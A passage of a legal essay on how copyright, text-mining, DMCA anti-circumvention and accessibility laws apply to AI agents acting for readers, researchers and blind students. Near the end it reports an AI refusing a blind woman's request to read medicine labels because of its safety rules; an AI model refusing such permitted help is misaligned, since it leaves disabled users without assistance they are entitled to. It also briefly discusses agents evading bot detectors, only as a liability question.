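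Early rulings depended on how closely chatbots' answers followed the originals. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organisation, over summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. He found that they differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. In October, he let novelists proceed with a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of *Game of Thrones* books, because the summaries repeated the plot, setting and characters. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects that, by that reasoning, Wikipedia's many plot summaries would infringe too. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because copyright protects the plot a novelist invents but not the facts a reporter describes.

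In November 2025, another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss a suit by Condé Nast and other publishers against the AI company Cohere. One of Cohere's answers contained eight of the ten paragraphs in a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes, which no provider could defend as reporting the facts in its own words.

Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in 2024. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster brought a similar suit, and the *New York Times* followed in December 2025. Perplexity's public defence, as Diab reports it, is close to the tool reading. The company says that its "user-driven agents" fetch a page only when a real person requests something specific, and do not store the page or train on it. Diab replies, correctly, that fetching a page probably still involves copying it, but under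 *Cablevision* the user could be the one who makes the copy.

Perplexity made a similar argument in August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss much of CNN's lawsuit over stories, videos and images. It said that it can't be liable for automated responses to its users' prompts (Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). The argument is stronger when a user asks for a particular CNN story than when a user asks a general question and Perplexity's system selects CNN's material.

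Some plaintiffs are suing the companies that supply AI developers with content. On 31 July, a judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's suit against SerpApi proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping (automatically collecting) its content to sell to Perplexity. In November, the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accused Brave, the browser maker, of being a "dealer" in scraped news, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. A company that collects articles in bulk before anyone asks for them can't easily argue that a reader, rather than the company, made the copies.

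As of February 2026, Diab had found no court decision on whether an AI summary that resembles its source can be fair use. The most advanced case is the suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, which covers both training and ChatGPT's answers. By early November, both sides were waiting for the court to rule on fair use without a trial, and the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The law on training was also unsettled (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). A Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot has reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*.

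Precedent favours publishers when a summary replaces the article. Diab notes that American courts have generally rejected fair use for services that sold abstracts or excerpts of news, and that the US Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when the output is a summary of the retrieved article. Courts have been more willing to allow copying that readers never see, as in *HathiTrust*, which concerned scanning library books to make them searchable.

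Diab thinks an AI deserves more credit than a collection of abstracts because users can question it, compare sources and ask for simpler explanations. He compares it to the video recorder in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), which had many lawful uses. The comparison supports the user better than the provider. In *Sony*, viewers made the recordings at home, on machines the company had only sold them, and the Supreme Court held that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use. A provider that fetches the article onto its own servers must first show, under *Cablevision*, that the user made the copy before it can rely on *Sony*.

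### If the user is the copier

A provider that persuades a court to treat its user as the copier may still be liable for helping the user infringe. The Supreme Court made such liability much harder to prove in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* on 25 March 2026.

Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally, and accused it of keeping those customers for their fees. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, or responsibility for someone else's copying.

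The Supreme Court reversed that finding. Contributory infringement now requires intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged infringement.

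If the homeowner's copying is fair use, nobody has infringed. But a homeowner who tells the AI agent to copy the whole article and post it on a neighbourhood website has probably infringed. If the law also treats the homeowner as the one who made the copy, the provider isn't liable merely because the newspaper had warned it that users do this. An AI agent that people also use for email and shopping is hardly tailored to infringement, but a product sold for extracting paywalled articles might be.

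Publishers could try to prove inducement from a provider's advertising. Diab says Perplexity has promoted its product as a substitute for visiting the original sources. Such advertising is useful evidence of market harm but weaker evidence of inducement, because a reader can skip a visit without infringing copyright.

Other routes to liability remain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in *Cox* but argued separately that other forms of secondary liability should survive, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). One established form, vicarious liability, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox. A provider that charges a flat fee could likewise argue that it doesn't profit directly from infringement, although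 it has more control over what its software does than Cox has over its customers' traffic.

*Cox* doesn't protect a provider that makes the copy itself, so publishers have a strong reason to argue that the provider is the copier. If that argument fails, *Cablevision* and *Cox* together may leave publishers able to sue only their readers. American law lets a court award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, and more if the infringement was wilful, which would be harsh for readers who assumed the software would copy only what the law allows.

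### Whether a website's terms can take fair use away

The newspaper could avoid the fair use argument by suing for breach of contract. Many websites now forbid automated copying or AI use in terms that visitors accept with a click. In *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails* (2025), Klosek and Teremi, who both work on library licensing and policy, describe a publisher that told the UC Berkeley library that AI rights would cost significantly more, but then couldn't supply the new terms or a price. The library's staff and students could read the material, but not with the help of an AI.

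In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California refused to let terms of service override copyright law in this way. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X sued because its terms prohibited scraping. Judge William Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced X's claims based on scraping. As Klosek and Teremi explain, he found that X's ban interfered with the statutory privilege of fair use.

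Much of his reasoning depended on who owned the posts. X's users held the copyrights and X had only a licence, so X was using its terms to claim control that Congress had given to other people. A newspaper usually owns its articles, or at least has an exclusive licence, so it could argue that it is only setting the conditions on which people may read them. But the point about fair use doesn't depend on ownership. If X can't use state contract law to override a federal privilege, it is hard to see why a newspaper could.

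Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, enforced a licence that barred customers from taking a program apart to study it, even though copyright law might have allowed that. *Bright Data* is only a trial court's decision, so the homeowner shouldn't rely on it if the newspaper's terms clearly forbid AI agents.

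Even if the homeowner won on this point, the newspaper could still cancel the subscription, just as Amazon could close a customer's account. The court in *Bright Data* stopped X from using contract law to prevent copying, but it didn't order X to serve anyone. A bill that Zoe Lofgren introduced in Congress in 2002 would have made non-negotiable terms unenforceable where they restricted fair use. Congress didn't pass it, and it would not have required a newspaper to keep a subscriber.

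### Reading for one person, millions of times

EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) argues that copying a work to analyse it is a classic fair use and remains one when a machine does it. It mainly defends search engines and AI training, which it says don't replace the originals. That reason is weaker for the homeowner's summary, because someone who reads it may never open the original article.

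A simpler argument for the AI agent is that it does what a friend could do. The homeowner could ask a friend to sit at the homeowner's computer, read the article and report what it says about the builder, and nobody would think the friend owed the newspaper a fee. Unlike the friend, software has to copy the article to read it, but that is how computers work, and the copying takes nothing more from the newspaper.

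Publishers answer that a provider does this for millions of people, while a friend does it once. Jurcys and Fenwick describe the *Times*'s warning that summaries could "obviate the need" to pay for a newspaper. Scale matters legally even in a dispute about one reader, because courts applying the fourth fair use factor consider what would happen if the practice became widespread. A newspaper that loses most of its visits loses advertising income and the chance to sell subscriptions, and may then be unable to pay a reporter to write about builders.

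But copyright doesn't give publishers a right to visits. A person who hears the news on the radio also has less reason to buy a paper. The lost traffic counts under the fourth factor only if the summary replaces the reporter's writing rather than just passing on the facts. Diab adds that the amount of lost traffic is disputed, and that evidence of how often users stop at the first answer would help courts decide.

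The argument from scale is weak against subscribers. If a million subscribers each have an AI agent summarise an article they have paid to read, the newspaper still has a million subscriptions. They may come to value the newspaper less and cancel, but they could also do that after reading it themselves. Courts should treat the agent's provider as the reader's instrument here, as long as the reader chose the article, the provider doesn't use its copy for anything else, and the summary doesn't follow the article's wording.

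Free articles are a harder case because advertisers pay for the visit, and an AI agent doesn't look at advertisements. Publishers lose revenue when millions of readers send software instead of visiting. But readers who use ad blockers cause a similar loss, and they don't infringe copyright merely by blocking advertisements.

The friend is no longer a good comparison once the provider keeps the article and uses it to answer other people. One subscriber's access would then serve readers who haven't paid, and the provider would be building a stock of other people's journalism to sell. That is worse than the conduct of the Ann Arbor copy shop, which at least made each coursepack for a particular class.

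Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents acting for readers and for authors should negotiate access and payment with each other. When a reader's agent skips the advertising on a free article, it could pay a very small fee instead. Such fees would be impractical if people had to agree on each price. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and they want institutions to supervise the agents. The fees should not apply to subscribers, who would otherwise pay once to read the article and again to have their own software read it to them.

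## Copying for research: text mining and digital locks

A sociologist who wants to know whether newspapers report more disputes with builders when house prices rise may need to analyse 20,000 articles. That is too many to read, but software can pick out the disputes, note their dates and compare them with house prices. This is called text and data mining. The software has to copy each article before analysing it, so without an exemption the sociologist would need every publisher's permission.

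American courts usually treat copying for research as fair use. The EU and the UK instead have exemptions in legislation that specify who may copy and for what purpose. American rules on digital locks, such as the encryption on an e-book, similarly list who may bypass them.

### The European and British exemptions

*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. The directive contains two exemptions for such mining. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019), the second covers many more users than the first but is considerably narrower in scope.

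Under Article 3, the European Union requires member states to let research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. A research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

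The organisation must have lawful access to the works, through a subscription or because they are free online. Kluwer Copyright Blog explains that publishers can't forbid this kind of mining by contract, because Article 7 makes such terms unenforceable. Margoni and Kretschmer therefore call Article 3 "imperative" in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*.

In the European Union, Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose, including profit. But rightholders can opt out, using "machine-readable means" for online content. Many websites try to do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may visit which pages. Creative Commons complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is still no agreed standard for opting out.

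Britain's exemption, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, dates from 2014. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Contracts can't override this either. Unlike Article 3, the exemption isn't limited to institutions, so a retired historian can use it.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The best-known case on these exemptions concerns LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes free datasets for training AI. One of them contains more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. LAION built it with software that downloaded pictures from the internet and checked whether each one matched its description. The published dataset links to the pictures but does not include them.

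One of the downloads was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION took from a stock photo agency's website. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms prohibited using "automated programs" to download or scrape its pictures. Kneschke sued for copyright infringement. LAION relied on the German versions of Articles 3 and 4 and on an older exemption for temporary copies.

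The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exemption, as IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reported. The court rejected the argument about temporary copies and didn't decide whether Article 4 applied, but it suggested that the agency's plain-language ban might count as machine-readable because AI can now understand ordinary sentences.

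The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025)). It held that LAION could rely on both mining exemptions. The judges disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out, finding the plain-language ban insufficient (heise online, *AI Training*). The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*).

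The ruling on opt-outs probably gives the providers of AI agents little protection. The appeal judges considered what software could interpret in 2021, when LAION downloaded the photograph. An AI agent that can summarise a newspaper's articles can also interpret a sentence in the newspaper's terms that forbids mining.

Kneschke also argued that commercial AI companies were behind LAION. The Regional Court accepted that companies might train their products on the dataset, but didn't think this made LAION's own work commercial, since LAION gave the dataset away to everyone. It also wasn't enough that some of LAION's members worked at AI companies. Kneschke would have had to show that a company both controlled LAION and got preferential access to its results.

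By that reasoning, a university can rent an AI agent from a company without losing the research exemption, because a supplier rarely has decisive influence over its customer. The answer might be different if an AI company founded a research institute, chose its projects and saw the results first.

In a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, a Munich court decided what happens when a trained model can reproduce a work, which neither Hamburg court had to do. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court distinguished the first LAION judgment and found that Article 4 didn't cover the memorised lyrics because they no longer served any mining function.

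### A researcher's AI agent

Suppose the sociologist works at an Austrian university whose library subscribes to the newspapers. They tell an AI agent to open the articles through the library's login and record each dispute in a table. The text of every article passes through the servers of the agent's provider, which, unlike the university, isn't a research organisation.

Article 3 probably covers the copying anyway. Under Recital 11 of the directive, research organisations remain the beneficiaries of the exemption but may rely on private partners to do the mining, "including by using their technological tools". In the terms of section 345 of the old Restatements of Agency, the university is privileged to have someone else do it. Few of the laws that people want to extend to AI agents are this clear about whether the beneficiary may have someone else do the work.

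However, recitals don't bind courts, and this one is about partnerships between universities and companies. An AI subscription that the sociologist bought with a personal credit card doesn't look much like one. The university would be better placed if it bought the service itself, under a contract that limited the provider to the research task and obliged it to keep the copies secure, as Article 3 requires. Creative Commons has asked the European Commission to clarify and broaden Article 3. It also wants a research exception without commercial restrictions, so that public-private partnerships can use it.

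If a court decided that the provider was copying on its own behalf, the provider would have to rely on Article 4, which would cover free articles whose publishers had not opted out. But the library's subscription gives lawful access to people attached to the university, and the provider isn't one of them. The provider would also have to respect opt-outs that the university could ignore under Article 3, and a publisher couldn't tell which article applied unless the agent identified the university.

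Neither exemption would apply if the provider kept the subscription articles to train its next model. Article 3 doesn't cover that training because it isn't the university's research, and Article 4 requires lawful access, which the provider doesn't have itself.

Britain's section 29A is less favourable. It allows one person to copy a work so that another can analyse it, but both must have lawful access. A librarian could make copies for the sociologist. But the copy becomes infringing if it is "transferred to any other person" without the copyright owner's permission, and sending the articles to the provider's servers looks like a transfer. The provider could reply that it only processes the text for the sociologist, as a rented computer would. Running the model on the university's own machines would avoid the problem.

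### Like Company v. Google

Counting disputes in 20,000 articles is clearly text mining. It is less clear whether summarising a single article for a reader counts, even though the definition is broad. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering a case about summaries by Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Like Company publishes free, advertising-funded news about Lake Balaton in Hungary. In July 2023, it reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium there. Somebody later asked Gemini for a summary. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that held 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no such pool, and a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

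The company is suing under Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers a right over how internet services use their publications online. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*). The Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, held a hearing in March 2026, according to the law firm Hengeler Mueller (2026), which represents Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November. The judges don't have to follow his advice and have not yet ruled.

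Two of the questions concern training AI models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers them hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles and because training isn't an online use of a press publication. He still gives a provisional view that Article 4 generally permits training.

The other two questions concern the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, explains that Szpunar would consider two things:

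1. Whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, especially by getting around a paywall or another effective technical barrier to access or extraction.
2. Whether its answer only reports the facts, or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Szpunar's opinion is mixed, though Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents it as a defeat for Google. According to Rijo, Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. But he also thinks the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe.

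Szpunar's view of who is responsible matters more for AI agents. He would hold a provider responsible for this use of articles if it is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. Article 15 doesn't apply to private or non-commercial uses by individual users, but on Szpunar's view that freedom doesn't automatically extend to the provider, which would like to argue that it merely carries out such a use for the person who typed the question. His view is much stricter than the American rule in *Cox*, under which a company isn't liable merely because it knows that its customers infringe.

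The homeowner's errand would probably pass Szpunar's test, because the AI agent would open the article with the homeowner's own password and report its facts in different words. The result is less certain if the newspaper also has a technical block against AI agents and the agent gets past it by looking like an ordinary browser.

Other scholars would give providers more freedom or want the Court to rule more narrowly. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that summaries which paraphrase an article within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. The European Copyright Society finds the Hungarian court's account of the facts unclear and urges caution because the judgment could have far-reaching effects on AI training.

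### Breaking a digital lock in the United States

An American researcher whose copying is fair use may still break the law by removing an e-book's encryption to make the copy. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 contains two bans, which *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) outlines.

The first forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting an e-book. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that a company had not circumvented such a measure when it used somebody else's password without permission. An AI agent that opens the newspaper's paywall with the homeowner's own password should be even less likely to violate this rule.

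The second ban is on supplying tools and services for circumvention. A product or service is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its main purpose is to circumvent access controls.
2. It has little other commercially significant use.
3. The supplier markets it for circumvention.

A general-purpose AI agent normally meets none of these conditions, even if a user could persuade it to write a program that decrypts e-books. A service advertised as an agent that unlocks any e-book would meet at least the third.

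The second ban can apply to a provider's software even when its customers are entitled to access the material the software reaches. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for people with paid accounts. Blizzard, the game's owner, used software called Warden to detect such programs and keep them off its servers, and MDY, Glider's maker, redesigned Glider to avoid detection. The court held that players didn't infringe copyright by using Glider, but that MDY had broken the ban on supplying circumvention tools. A website could make a similar claim against a provider that designs its AI agent to evade a bot detector, if the detector controls access to copyrighted material.

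### Exemptions for users but not suppliers

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the first ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Each exemption lasts three years and can be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) describes the beneficiaries as "persons who engage in certain noninfringing uses" of particular kinds of works.

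The exemptions don't apply to the ban on supplying circumvention tools. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), an exemption is a defence only to a claim that someone circumvented an access control. For example, a blind reader may be allowed to remove the lock that stops an e-book from being read aloud, but the company that sells the necessary program remains liable. Many beneficiaries can't write such a program themselves, so their exemption may be of little use.

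Congress exempted suppliers in section 1201(j), a permanent exemption for security testing with the computer owner's permission that also lets people develop and distribute tools for the testing. The Librarian of Congress has no power to add such a provision to the three-year exemptions.

### The repair exemption

The history of the repair exemption shows how far the Librarian can go to help people who need assistance. Manufacturers lock the software in modern cars and tractors, and a mechanic may have to get past the lock to diagnose a fault. In 2015 the Librarian exempted this, but only when it was "undertaken by the authorized owner" of the vehicle, so farmers couldn't legally have a mechanic unlock their tractors.

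The Librarian removed those words in 2018. The exemption now applies when circumvention is a necessary step in diagnosing, repairing or lawfully modifying the vehicle, no matter who does it, so a mechanic can use it as well as the farmer. This is the closest the three-year rules come to section 345.

But the Copyright Office declined to say whether a mechanic who does this for customers is supplying an illegal circumvention service. The mechanic can argue that the business mainly repairs tractors, which is a good argument if the garage unlocks software as one step in a repair but a poor one if it only unlocks software.

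The new wording could likewise cover an AI agent that clears a fault code for the farmer. It matters little whether a court regards the farmer or the provider as breaking the lock, because the exemption covers both. Under the 2015 wording, the outcome would have depended on the answer.

Congress went further for mobile phones in 2014. The Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act lets a phone's owner, or "another person at the direction of the owner", unlock the phone to change networks. A legislature that wanted AI agents to share their users' exemptions could copy that wording.

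### Text mining and security research

The text-mining exemption is much stricter about who may act. It covers a researcher at a non-profit university, or a student or staff member "at the direction of such researcher", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. The purpose must be scholarly research and teaching. The university must also own the works or have a licence without a time limit, so an ordinary annual subscription isn't enough.

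This exemption permits delegation, but only within the university. An AI provider is neither a student nor a member of staff, so it can't break the locks for the sociologist. The sociologist could argue that they are breaking the locks themselves, using the AI agent as a tool. Even if a court accepted this, the exemption would still require the university to keep the works secure and restrict who has access to them, which would be hard if the agent sent whole books to a provider's servers. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes lawful acquisition and adequate security as conditions of the exemption.

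The Librarian of Congress widened the text-mining exemption in 2024 to give researchers at other universities access to a collection, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The change helps a sociologist whose own university can't afford to build a collection, but it doesn't help companies or researchers without a university.

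Anyone may use the exemption for security research, because it doesn't name a profession or an institution. They must be looking for security flaws in good faith, take care not to harm the public, and either have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer system. A company that tests a router it has bought can therefore use an AI agent, whether a court attributes the circumvention to the company or to the agent's provider. The exemption doesn't protect against liability under other laws, such as the CFAA.

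In 2024, the Copyright Office refused to add an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as tests for bias. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies that control the online systems, not from section 1201. For example, if a company closes a researcher's account for asking its AI model forbidden questions, an exemption that lets the researcher break digital locks would not require the company to reopen the account.

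### The rulemaking for 2027

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Office has reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the exemptions without a full review. The Register supports renewing the text-mining exemption but acknowledges that licences create limitations, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *ARL Weekly News Roundup* (2026).

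The remaining exemption lets people get past the locks on medical devices to repair them. Opponents raised enough objections that supporters will have to prove their case again. The Office has grouped this petition and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, one of which covers software repair. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Replies are due a month later.

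Suppliers will still need a change in the statute, whatever the Librarian grants. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress make it easier for beneficiaries to get help from others. The usual objection is that a program that unlocks e-books for scholars works as well for pirates, and its maker can't control who uses it.

This objection is weaker for an AI agent that runs on its provider's servers. The provider could check that a user belongs to a university, unlock only books that the university owns and keep a record of each one. But unlike a company that only sells a program, it would then hold unlocked copies. A law exempting such a provider from the tool ban would have to require it to delete the copies when the research was finished and forbid it to train on them.

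## Making works readable for disabled people

A blind student who buys a printed textbook can't read it until a person or a machine turns the pages into speech, braille or text that software can read aloud. That normally means copying the book, and often someone else makes the copy for the student. Accessibility laws therefore specify who may act for the reader, and they differ on who that is.

They largely agree that the reader is anyone whose disability prevents them from reading print in the ordinary way, including blind people, many people with dyslexia and people who can't hold a book.

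### Who may make the copy

Countries adopted the *Marrakesh Treaty to Facilitate Access to Published Works* in 2013 to make more books available in accessible formats. The treaty, available in full on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, sets out what national copyright laws should allow.

Article 4(2), which the legal database IPPT reproduces, describes two groups who may make copies. Organisations serving disabled readers may make and supply copies if they work on a non-profit basis and change only what accessibility requires. Under Article 4(2)(b), a reader with lawful access to the work, or "someone acting on his or her behalf" such as a carer, may also make a copy for the reader's personal use. That person may also help the reader use the copy. This part has no non-profit condition, so a student could pay a helper to record a textbook.

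*Directive (EU) 2017/1564 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) put the treaty into EU law. Its Article 3(1)(a), as EU Monitor reproduces it, covers copies made by "a beneficiary person, or a person acting on their behalf". In law, "a person" can be a company, but recital 9, which isn't binding, describes the helper as "a natural person", meaning a human being. A court that followed the recital would exclude an AI provider.

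The helper's permission also covers less than an organisation's. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU opens copyright's eyes to the blindness world* (2019) explains that readers and their helpers may make copies, but only authorised entities may distribute or lend them. The European Commission's *Authorised entities in the context of Directive (EU) 2017/1564* (2019) defines these as bodies that a member state has authorised or recognised to provide education or accessible reading on a non-profit basis, along with public institutions and non-profit organisations that do similar work.

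The specific American exemption does not cover individual helpers. Section 121 of the Copyright Act, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2024), makes it lawful "for an authorized entity to reproduce or to distribute" published books in accessible formats, exclusively for eligible readers. An authorized entity is a non-profit organisation or government agency whose primary mission includes specialised services for disabled people, so neither a student nor the student's roommate qualifies. Article 4(3) of the treaty allows this because it lets countries meet their obligations through other exceptions, which in the United States means mainly fair use.

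### Authors Guild v. HathiTrust

Starting in 2004, Google scanned millions of books for university libraries. In 2008 some of the universities set up HathiTrust as a shared digital library. At the time of the litigation, it had about eighty member institutions and more than ten million works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*. Anyone could search the books for a word and see the page numbers where it appeared. Only people who could show they were unable to read print got the full text, according to JD Supra.

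The Authors Guild sued HathiTrust in 2011. The trial judge ruled that giving print-disabled readers access was fair use, and that section 121 also allowed it because university libraries have "a primary mission" of serving such readers (Tushnet (2014), *Success has many copies*). In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit agreed that the access was fair use and didn't need to decide whether section 121 applied.

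The appeals judges didn't think putting a book into an accessible format was transformative, because a blind reader wants the book for the same reason as a sighted one. But the law firm Weil (2014) notes that the court didn't treat this as decisive. Congress had given copying for a blind person as an example of fair use when it wrote the Copyright Act, and the Supreme Court had repeated the example in *Sony*, the video recorder case. The judges also found that publishers had no significant market to lose, since they hardly sold books in formats these readers could use.

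The example from Congress is about who the copy is for, and none of this requires the copier to be a library. A student who scans their own textbook has at least as good a claim as HathiTrust, which copied millions of books before any particular reader asked for them.

A commercial provider has a weaker claim than HathiTrust, which earned nothing from the copying, checked that its readers had disabilities and used books that its members had bought. The finding about the market is also more than a decade old. Publishers now sell many audiobooks and e-books that work with reading software, and a court would have to ask whether the provider's service competes with them. The provider's claim would be strongest for a textbook that has no accessible edition.

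### Who may unlock an e-book

Many e-books carry encryption that stops other software from reading them aloud. Section 1201 normally forbids removing this encryption, but one of the three-year exemptions covers e-books whose encryption interferes with screen readers or other assistive technology. The exemption applies when an eligible reader has lawfully obtained the book and the rights owner has received the normal price, or when an authorized entity has lawfully obtained the book and uses it under section 121.

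In the first situation, the exemption specifies who must have obtained the book but not who must remove the lock. A sighted friend who unlocks the student's copy can therefore argue that the exemption covers the friend too, much as the repair exemption can cover a mechanic. But a company still can't safely sell the student a program that removes the lock, because the exemption doesn't cover suppliers.

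An AI agent could fill that gap if the student asked it to write a small program that unlocks the one book. But the agent may refuse, because its provider can't easily tell the student from a pirate. *Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026), an article by a software architect who helps the American Council of the Blind with AI projects, describes a similar refusal. A blind woman wanted an AI to read her husband's medicine labels, but its safety rules prevented it. Lamb asks providers to treat an accessibility need as an important signal when they set such rules. Doing so would be easier to justify for a pill bottle than for a locked e-book, where a false claim of need costs the publisher a sale.

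### An AI agent reads a textbook

Suppose the student has bought an electronic biology textbook and asks an AI agent to read it aloud and describe the diagrams. The agent has to copy the text and diagrams to do this, and it may save the descriptions for the student to study later.

If the whole agent runs on the student's laptop, the treaty and the directive clearly cover what it does. The student is the beneficiary, has lawful access and makes the copy for personal use, using software as a tool. Both texts also cover illustrations in a book, so the diagrams are included. In the United States, section 121 doesn't help the student, but fair use very probably does. If the book is locked, the e-book exemption lets the student unlock it.

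Now suppose the agent runs on a commercial provider's servers, and the provider keeps a copy of the book so the student can ask more questions tomorrow.

Under the treaty, a country could treat the provider as "someone" acting for the student. Recital 9 of the EU directive suggests otherwise, so the provider would do better to argue that the student is still making the copy, using a rented computer. The directive requires the copy to be for the beneficiary's exclusive use, so this argument is reasonable while the provider keeps the book only for the student, but fails if the provider trains a model on it.

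The case is harder when a second blind student buys the same textbook. The provider could save computing time by reusing the descriptions of several hundred diagrams that it made for the first student, as a library for the blind does. But it would then be supplying accessible copies to the public, which the EU reserves for authorised entities. The provider could work for a university or charity that qualifies as one, or ask a member state to recognise a non-profit service of its own. Recital 9 expressly allows authorised entities to be private organisations.

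Section 121 doesn't help the provider in either case, because a company that sells subscriptions isn't a non-profit organisation. On fair use, the provider could point out that the Second Circuit let HathiTrust keep several complete copies because its search system needed them. The provider has a similar need to keep the student's textbook for tomorrow's questions. A court that followed the Ann Arbor copy shop case would still weigh the provider's profit against fair use. The lock is a more serious problem, because unlocking customers' e-books on the provider's servers would be a circumvention service, which the exemption doesn't cover. The student would have to unlock the book before uploading it.

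Accuracy matters more here than in an ordinary summary. Organisations that rely on the treaty's first route may change only what accessibility requires. An agent that shortens a chapter or invents a label on a diagram changes more than that. Lamb describes a blind developer whose AI coding assistant never mentioned that the letters on his screen were cut off at the bottom. Similarly, a student whose agent leaves out half a diagram may not find out until the exam.

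### Websites that block AI agents

Copyright exceptions let someone make a copy, but they don't require a website to give anyone access. Disability discrimination law sometimes requires that access. A shop that serves the public may have to change its ordinary rules for a disabled customer, and a ban on AI agents could be one of those rules.

Blind people use screen readers, programs that speak the text of a page or send it to a braille display. A screen reader goes through a page in order and depends on how well the site's developers labelled it. Lamb argues that an AI can instead answer a question such as what on the page matters to this user, and calls AI "unambiguously" assistive technology for blind people. Other disabled people may benefit too. *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025), by the accessibility consultancy TetraLogical, mentions people who depend on a keyboard, find crowded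 pages overwhelming or get nauseous from websites. The shopping assistant it describes couldn't complete the checkout, a limit TetraLogical considers reasonable for security.

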